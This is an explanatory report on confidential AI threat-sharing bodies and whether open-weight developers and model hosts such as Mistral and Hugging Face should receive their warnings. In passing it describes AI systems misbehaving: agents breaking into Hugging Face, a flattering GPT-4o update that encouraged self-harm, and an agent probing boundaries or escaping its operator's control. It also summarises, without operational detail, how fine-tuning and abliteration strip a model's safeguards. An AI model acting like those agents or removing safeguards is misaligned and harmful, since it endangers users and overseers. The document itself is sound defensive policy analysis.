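# Whether open-weight developers and model-hosting platforms belong in a frontier AI warning community

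## What is a frontier AI warning community, and who is in one now?

A frontier AI warning community is a vetted group of organisations that tell one another in confidence about attacks on advanced AI models, flaws in those models and dangerous abilities found in testing, before the public knows. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A warning might describe a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safety training (a "jailbreak"), a group of hackers trying to steal a company's models, or a test result suggesting that the next models will really help someone build a biological weapon. The other members then have some time to check their own systems before they face the same problem.

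No organisation goes by this name. The closest existing equivalent is an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It remains unsettled whether such a group should also include companies best known for publishing models that anyone can download, such as the French developer Mistral, and the platforms that distribute those models, especially Hugging Face.

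Once other people hold copies of a published model, a developer that learns of a flaw cannot repair or withdraw them all. This is a reason to doubt that a warning would help the developer much, but equally a reason to want the warning before publication. Nobody seems to have argued at length in public about whether open-weight developers and hosting platforms should be members, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from the published rules of existing bodies and from which organizations have signed which agreements.

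### Open weights and the firms that handle them

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a licensed provider's, and users send requests over the internet. If the developer learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain the model, add a filter or block an account, and the change reaches every user at once.

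Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The term is narrower than "open source", because the developer may withhold the training data and code. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further on their own examples, compress it to fit a smaller computer or merge it with another model. The result is a derivative model, and its maker need not tell the original developer that it exists.

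A model can pass through several kinds of firm between its developer and the end user. A hosting platform stores models that others have made and lets people download them. An inference provider, such as Fireworks AI, runs models on its own servers for paying users, so they don't need the hardware themselves. A downstream user is anyone who runs or adapts a model that someone else trained, or builds a product on it. These roles overlap a good deal. Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models and also sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, so the FMF already includes two large inference providers.

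A warning to the developer of an open-weight model does not reach most of the people who run the model. Someone has to pass it on, and each additional recipient makes the warning harder to keep secret.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as the same, which helps in sorting the various bodies that have appeared since. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange in which all members give and receive findings ahead of any particular accident. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets defined criteria. It normally goes one way, from company to government, and usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage from an incident and recovering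 from it. This falls mainly to the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff, with outside lawyers or forensic consultants where needed.

A warning community is defined by sharing, as distinct from response and reporting. Suppose a developer notices that customers are using a new jailbreak to have its model write malware. It responds by closing the accounts and changing the filter. If the case crosses a legal threshold, it must also report it to the authorities. Sharing means sending the wording of the jailbreak to, say, five competitors, whose models may well be vulnerable to it too.

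The Forum wants to keep sharing separate from reporting because it thinks companies will hold back if what they tell competitors can lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost commercial advantage. It therefore advises against making participation in the exchange trigger a legal duty to report. In its view, near misses and odd signals that fall short of the reporting threshold belong in the voluntary channel. The distinction is sound, though the Forum has an interest in drawing it, since its own members would carry the reporting duties and would presumably prefer narrow ones.

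### The FMF agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate that included setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks. Before there was any agreement, it tried informal notification. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious use, the Forum saw to it that researchers at the other firms heard about them. Then, on 28 March 2025, came the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary, and at its launch the Forum restricted it to member firms. It covers the following:

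- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws: jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they get in and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy as the examples.

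These categories do not all apply equally to open-weight models. Part of the "threats" category concerns theft, which is not a risk for weights that anyone can already download. Capabilities of concern matter at least as much for an open-weight developer as for a closed one, because publishing the weights makes those capabilities available to everyone.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, including threat detection, model evaluations, better safeguards and safety research. The list suits a company that looks after its own models. A hosting platform would most want to act on models made by others, and none of the nine purposes clearly covers that, although the entry on monitoring and detection systems might be read to include it.

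It is hard to tell how much the members have exchanged. The Frontier Model Forum reported in a progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that member firms had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. In its May brief, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms. These are the organiser's own statements and include no counts or worked case, so they establish little more than that members share some information.

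To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must meet the criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page. It must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also conduct safety reviews throughout a model's lifecycle that may lead it to delay or suspend deployment, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must help fund and take part in the Forum's work for at least three years.

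Neither the criteria nor the Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention model weights, so publishing them does not disqualify a company, at least on paper.

### Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face

Meta, which develops both closed and open-weight models, is already in the community. It joined the FMF in May 2024, so it was among the signatories of March 2025. Tech.eu noted in October 2026 that OpenAI and Google, which are also members, have released open-weight models too. At least half of the current members have therefore released a model they cannot recall.

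Each of those firms also runs closed models, so a warning about a jailbreak would be useful to them even if they published no open weights. Their presence shows that the Forum tolerates open-weight publishing by companies that would qualify without it, but not how the Forum would treat a company known mainly for open weights.

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The Forum's membership page lists only criteria and members, so Mistral may have been refused, decided not to apply or never discussed joining. Whether its models are capable enough to qualify depends largely on how strictly the Forum interprets "frontier". An open-weight developer could meet the other conditions (published risk guidelines, reviews that can stop a release, three years of funding) if it chose to. The review before release matters more for such a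 developer than for a closed one, because it cannot recall the weights once they are published.

Hugging Face differs from both because it mainly distributes models trained by others. Nvidia said in September 2026 that more than 18 million people and over 200,000 companies used the platform, and that users had shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on it (UA.News, *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, citing CNBC). The company also sells infrastructure and collaboration tools, and developed Safetensors, a file format for weights that prevents hidden code from running when someone opens the file.

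The FMF criteria fit a company like Hugging Face poorly because they are written for applicants with their own models to test, while most of what Hugging Face could do with a warning would involve other developers' models. Whether offering 3 million models for download counts as deploying frontier models "at scale" is open to interpretation. A platform could perhaps present its power to remove a listing as its version of a review that can suspend deployment.

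Hugging Face's ownership is also about to change. The chip designer Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. It expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would stay open across models, clouds and computing platforms, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. The purchase had not closed by late October. By then the US Justice Department was asking whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed sources in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

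Nvidia is not an FMF member either. If the deal goes through, anyone who wants to invite Hugging Face will have to decide whether Nvidia, as its parent, may also see the warnings. Nvidia sells chips across the industry and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Has the FMF begun to open up?

In the February update, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also planned to set up further channels to governments and other "relevant stakeholders", and to share tools that others in the field could use but that are too sensitive to publish. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to other frontier companies.

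There is no public sign that the pilot has started. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed the February and May documents but no launch, and no later news report appears to mention one. This is weak evidence, since a confidential scheme could add a partner without announcing it. Still, the public record shows no company outside the six receiving warnings under the agreement.

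The plan's wording favours Mistral over Hugging Face. Mistral can at least claim to be a frontier AI company in the Forum's sense, while a platform like Hugging Face would more naturally be one of the "relevant stakeholders", for whom the Forum has given no date. Under the plan, a firm might also be able to receive warnings without full membership, and so perhaps without the three-year financial commitment, but the Forum has not published terms for outside participants.

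### The other circles

Several other groups took shape in 2026. Some include Mistral and Hugging Face, but none is yet known to run a confidential exchange like the FMF's.

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, partly argues to policymakers that open models are a defensive asset and that blanket restrictions on them would weaken defenders. In practice, the alliance aims to build open security tools and use them to find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities. The inaugural partners included Mistral and Hugging Face, along with Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, SpaceXAI and about a hundred others, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

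The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the Alliance and vets applicants. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, as Tech.eu reported. When someone asked whether rivals would share information, he conceded that market pressures would always lead some firms to ask whether it was in their interest, and pointed to the number of participants. That number doesn't do much to answer the question, because a group that large can maintain a set of tools very well but would probably find it harder to keep a secret.

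On 4 August 2026 the Alliance's members proposed something closer to a warning community, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and those affected would get timely notice. Participants would then analyse the cases together and could publish tests and detection rules for everyone. The same process would apply to open and closed systems, under independent governance that no single vendor could control. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. In August SAFE was a draft with an open call for proposals. If the Alliance builds it as drafted, Mistral and Hugging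 Face could belong to a warning community without the FMF's consent.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a pledge that President Emmanuel Macron of France presented on 9 November 2026 after a meeting at the Élysée. Mistral, Hugging Face, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. In the third commitment, the signatories declare themselves "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alert systems essential (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

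The operative language after that is softer. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system, and other early signals of serious harm. This includes sharing between AI companies, between governments, and between companies and governments. The signatories also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be, but they have not yet agreed that there should be one.

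In the same text, frontier developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. They want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. It is unusual for Mistral and OpenAI to sign such a statement together, and it gives a future alert scheme at least one subject that directly concerns open weights.

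The lists of signatories vary. The Dutch government names nine states and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, the additional company being Sakana AI of Japan, and says the declaration remains open to new endorsements. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also says it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

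A different group of companies signed the White House's accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to have its own monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These milestones cover each company's internal controls and do not include exchanging warnings with the other companies.

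Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a body of their own, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, and gave the end of the year or early 2027 as the hoped-for launch date. The body is modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Its planned work includes support for outside testing before release, qualifications for auditors and guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This work places the body on the reporting side of the FMF's distinction.

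The Standards Authority still matters for membership because it would help decide which models count as frontier models. 李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, that the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold. The planners had not settled the membership rules, and some people in the industry feared that the body would make it harder for open-source developers to help write the standards. If other groups adopted the Authority's definition of a frontier company, that definition could also affect who receives warnings.

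The US government has been planning an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. Firms in particular sectors of critical infrastructure already use such centres to share news of threats, but this would be the first centre for a technology instead of a sector. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it jointly to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of the Commerce Department) and the Department of Homeland Security. An official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a draft memo was circulating but there was no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel they needed a parallel group.

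There has been little visible progress since then. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, pointed out in November that the administration's new AI task force did not include CISA. Ten days later, the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. The government also has not said who could join an AI-ISAC, so it is unclear whether a French company such as Mistral would be eligible.

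Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a related channel that already exists in the US, a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It collects and checks reports of vulnerabilities that AI models have found in ordinary software, then passes them to those who can fix them. The FMF agreement instead covers flaws in the AI models themselves.

| Body | Date and status | What it does | Meta | Mistral | Hugging Face | Other companies |
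|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | In force since March 2025 | **Exchanges confidential warnings** | Yes | No | No | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Began July 2026 | Shares tools; confidential exchange (SAFE) proposed in August 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, about 100 more |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Pledge, including early warning; no channel yet | No | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others |
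| White House accord | 2026; first deadlines 31 December | Pledge on internal controls | Yes | No | No | Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Would set standards, including for incident reporting | Not expected in first evaluations | Undecided | Undecided | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it |
| US AI-ISAC | Planned, no date | Would exchange threat information | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No members yet |

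Meta is not in any of these bodies with Mistral or Hugging Face. It belongs to the FMF and signed the White House accord, while the other two joined the Alliance and signed the Paris Call. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the FMF and the Alliance, and Microsoft also signed the Paris Call. People at both companies could in principle pass information between the two groups, but they presumably may not do so under an agreement that the FMF restricted to its members.

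## What can a developer do with a warning once its weights are public?

A developer that receives a warning after publishing a model's weights can repair the copy on its own servers, publish a corrected version and tell users about the problem. It can't make anyone install the correction or stop using the old version. A warning's value therefore depends mostly on when it arrives and whether the people who run the model would want the problem fixed.

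### Why publication cannot be undone

The developer uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, and every download puts a complete copy on someone else's machine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). The number of users is smaller, because one person or automated system may download the model many times, but OpenAI probably cannot contact most of them.

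Some people who download the weights upload their copies to other sites. These mirrors remain if the developer deletes the original, and a single surviving copy is enough to restart distribution. Other people make derivative models, which often inherit a flaw from the original but have a different name, so a company that searches its systems for the affected model may miss them. Casper and colleagues add that many parties in several countries often handle an open-weight model, and that any of these parties can introduce a new fault.

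A downloaded model can also run on a machine with no connection to the developer. The developer then receives no record of how people use the model, and updates take effect only if the operator installs them.

The operator controls the safeguards too. Developers often place filters around a model to check requests and answers, but anyone who runs the model can switch these off. Safety training changes the weights, so its effects take more effort to remove, though skilled people can do it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this harder.

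In April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. It has no way to do the same for users running their own copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, which would make it harder to find, but existing copies would keep working.

### What a warning allows at each stage

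| Stage | Open-weight developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Remove hazardous text from the training data; protect the unfinished weights from theft | The same, with the option of relying on filters later |
| Testing before release | Look for the reported flaw or ability, including in deliberately altered copies; retrain; postpone or cancel | The same, though altered copies matter less because users don't hold the weights |
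| Access through the developer's servers | Add filters, close accounts, watch for the reported misuse, hold back the weights | The same, for as long as the model is in service |
| Publication of weights | Choose whether to publish, which version and under what licence | No such stage |
| Afterwards | Repair its own servers; publish a corrected version; alert known users; improve the next model | Repair, restrict or withdraw the model for everyone |

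Before publishing a model's weights, an open-weight developer can do nearly the same things about a warning as a closed developer, but only the open-weight developer has to find the problem before the publication date.

Official checks don't make up for this in the United States. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but so far does not cover open ones. An open-weight developer therefore depends more on its own tests and on whatever other companies choose to tell it.

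Once a model's weights are public, the usefulness of a warning depends on who the flaw harms. Suppose a malicious web page can take control of an AI agent built on the model. The company running the agent is the victim, so it will probably install a corrected version if it hears about one. Now suppose the warning is about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The people the developer worries about downloaded the model for that ability and will keep the old version. Among the kinds of information that the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange, many software vulnerabilities and cases of poisoned training data resemble the first example, while most capabilities of concern resemble the second.

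Publishing a correction also carries a risk, because anyone can compare the corrected version with the old one and try to work out what was wrong. Conventional software already has this problem. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Weights are much harder to interpret than program code, so a corrected model may reveal less about the flaw. A developer would still be wise to warn the companies it knows before publishing the correction.

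### Which safeguards survive publication?

Most safety training doesn't last long once an attacker can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for making a model resist tampering generally failed within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning hazardous material in the first place.

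Their filter first set aside any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, and a small language model then judged whether the document was hazardous. The strictest version skipped the model's review and removed all the documents set aside, 8.42% of those in the main training phase. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

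The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge but contain no dangerous instructions. They then trained the filtered models on the missing material to see how quickly the models would recover it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the competing safeguards withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

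They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. This quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics, but the filtered models still lacked knowledge of those topics. For an open-weight developer, filtering's ability to survive ordinary training may be as useful as its resistance to attack, since most people who modify a model don't want to make it dangerous.

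The filtered models could still use hazardous information given to them, for instance through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The models were also small and, by design, weaker than the best of their size. It is not known whether the result holds for a model a hundred times larger. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

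Filtering may also be least suited to cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues review the later evidence and find that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can separate abilities as closely related as attacking a network and defending one. Filtering doesn't always work in biology either. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. The cut made no substantial difference to biology scores when OpenAI compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

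That comparison comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes the tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. Safety tests usually measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but only in the version the developer released. The OpenAI team instead asked how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They further trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the training didn't damage the model's general abilities. The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with leading open-weight models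 from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field.

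OpenAI was deciding whether to release its own product, so outside replication would be useful. But the design is sensible, and one known bias works against the company. The team didn't give the competing open models the same hostile training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only the attack methods of 2025, and people will find better ways to alter the same published weights.

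A warning could make this kind of test much better. A developer can't try every way of bringing out a dangerous ability, but another company may already have found one that works and could tell the open-weight developer what to test without sharing its closed model. The developer would still decide how to respond. OpenAI gave extra weight to the fact that other open models scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and a developer might use the same reasoning to go ahead despite a warning.

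A warning is most useful to an open-weight developer before release, at least for misuse, and much more useful if it arrives before training, when the developer can still filter the data. Once the model exists, filtering may mean training again from scratch, and the main choice left is whether to publish. Some flaws appear only when a large number of people use a model, so a warning about them before release can only draw on experience with other models.

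### Three weeks with Mistral Large 4

Mistral, for example, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own servers on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. During the 23 days in between, outsiders could use the model while Mistral could still change or withdraw it.

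Suppose that on 10 October another company had warned Mistral about a jailbreak that worked on several models. Mistral could have tested for it that day, blocked it on its servers and trained the model to refuse requests that used it before publishing the weights. The weights would then have been harder to misuse casually, though someone with the right skills could have removed the new training.

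A warning about a dangerous cyber ability would have led to a harder decision. Mistral could have tested an altered copy within the three weeks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, if it had the staff and tools ready. But it presumably could not have retrained Mistral Large 4 on filtered data in that time, because the model has about a trillion parameters. The strongest response would have been to postpone publication or keep the full model on Mistral's servers, which would have broken a public promise.

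Mistral kept to its schedule. It conceded that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. By its own measurements, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, more than any other open model in the comparison. That figure is useful for judging the version Mistral published, but gives little indication of what a determined attacker could turn it into. News.at mentions no outside warning during the preview, and Mistral would not have received one through the Frontier Model Forum because it is not a member.

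The preview could still have been useful without any such exchange. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. Mistral gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised variant of the model, so it is already willing to keep some versions behind controlled access.

Mistral has more influence after publication than the developer of a small model would. Anyone who wants to offer Mistral Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence. The examples in Mistral's documentation all run the model on eight graphics processors, so few people can use it at home. Many users will probably reach it through inference providers that have a contract with Mistral and could add a filter soon after receiving a warning. These filters wouldn't stop an attacker with suitable hardware,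 but a warning in November could still protect many people.

### How much notice would a warning give?

A warning could also come from a company that has found a new ability in its own closed model. An open-weight developer would then have until its models caught up to prepare. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January.

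Epoch compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag rises to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model to score higher than the closed one. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers don't always release their best models.

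If a company discovered a new ability in January and released the model in March, the best open model would match it in July, going by Epoch's average lag. A warning in January would give an open-weight developer six months to prepare, and one at release would give four. But by March the developer could probably learn much of the warning's content from the company's public documentation. Google, for example, wrote in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview that a model released within months might reach one of its critical capability levels, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. The confidential warning in January would therefore add two months' notice and any details too sensitive to publish.

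Four months is enough time to run hostile tests, change the refusal training and plan a staged release. It may well be too short to filter the next model's training data, because a developer that expects to release in July has probably started training by March. This is an inference, since developers seldom publish their training schedules, but it suggests that closed companies would have to share test results well before release for the results to affect another company's training data.

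The lag also varies by subject. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months for cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

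In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 remained significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag in cybersecurity may therefore be somewhat longer than Epoch's general average, though the tests differ too much to show whether it has recently grown. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

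These estimates describe the leading open-weight models, several of which come from Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. Chinese open models score higher than Mistral Large 4 on one widely used index, according to Mistral's own documentation. Mistral would therefore tend to have more notice than average of a new ability, while the companies with the least notice are outside the Frontier Model Forum and would not receive its warnings. A warning to Mistral alone could improve Mistral's release without changing when the ability first becomes freely available.

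### What a shutdown mechanism can mean

Stanciuc reported that Mistral and the other companies behind the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI. A closed developer can keep that promise by stopping the model on its own servers and those of its licensed providers. Nobody can stop every copy of a model whose weights are public. Building a switch into the weights wouldn't change that, because people who can alter the weights could try to remove the switch, and an offline copy would never receive the shutdown signal.

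Mistral could still shut down its own service and end the licences of companies that offer the model to others. It could also give operators tools and instructions for stopping an AI agent that behaves dangerously. These would help a company that has lost control of its own agent, since the company wants the agent to stop and controls the machine it runs on, but they wouldn't stop someone who is deliberately using the model for an attack. Mistral would also need help from the platforms that distribute the model to slow the spread of further copies.

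## What can a hosting platform do with a warning?

A hosting platform can stop people from downloading a model from its own servers, whoever made the model. It can also contact some of the model's users. It can't delete copies that people already hold, and it has no power over other sites. A warning is therefore most useful to a platform when a dangerous model is new and few people have downloaded it.

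### What Hugging Face's rules allow

Hugging Face keeps each model or dataset in a repository, a page with the files attached. Its Content Policy lets staff ask the uploader for changes, lower the repository's ranking, tag it, disable access to it or suspend the account. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for resolving complaints. The policy makes clear violations, including malicious code, "subject to immediate action", and it also lets Hugging Face moderate new kinds of content as machine learning develops.

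Hugging Face therefore already has the authority to act on many warnings. It is less obvious that a model with a newly discovered jailbreak breaks any rule. The developer might reasonably object to losing its page over a flaw that competing models share.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists milder steps for models that the community flags as high-risk. The company considers showing the model less prominently, disabling access to it, and asking the owner to restrict access or make it private, which works only if the owner agrees.

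| Power | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disable access to a repository | New downloads from that page | Existing copies, renamed uploads, other sites |
| Gate a model (make people request access) | Anonymous downloads | Earlier downloads, false identities, copies that users upload elsewhere |
| Scan uploads | Known malware and some suspicious code | Disguised malware, jailbreaks, dangerous abilities |
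| Label a model or lower its ranking | Downloads by people who read the page and want a safe model | Programs that download automatically, people who want the dangerous version |
| Suspend an account | More uploads from that account | New accounts, copies that other users made |
| Trace derivative models | Nothing directly, but it shows where else to act | Models whose makers don't declare their origin |
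| Notify users | Continued use by people who want a correction | Anonymous users, people who ignore the message |

With gating, the developer of an open-weight model knows some of what a closed developer knows about its users. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must share their username and email address with the developer before they can open the files. The developer can approve requests automatically or individually, and can withdraw a user's access later. Withdrawing access stops the user from downloading the files again, but not from running the copy they have. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so a warning may go to an employee who has since left the company that runs the model.

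Scanning, by contrast, needs no warning to start. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change. If the scanner marks a file as unsafe, the page displays a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. Security companies scan the platform too. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models by April 2025. Many of these may be harmless, since developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to store code with weights. These scanners look for harmful code, so they would not detect that a model can help plan a cyberattack.

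Hugging Face doesn't always use its powers against content that its rules prohibit. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of models for making sexual images of real people without their consent, suggested that the company mostly reacts to complaints. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the platform produced fake nude images without users having to bypass safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Hugging Face can learn where to look from a warning, but it still needs staff who will check the claim and act on it.

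### Finding a model's derivatives

If a flaw passes from a model to its derivatives, the platform has to find those derivatives before it can label them or notify their makers. Hugging Face lets uploaders declare which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these declarations to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models.

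One of their examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model. If Hugging Face wrote only to the makers of those 18, it would miss the other 128 models. All 128 descend from two of the 18, so a missing declaration on either of those two would disconnect all of that model's descendants from Granite 3.1.

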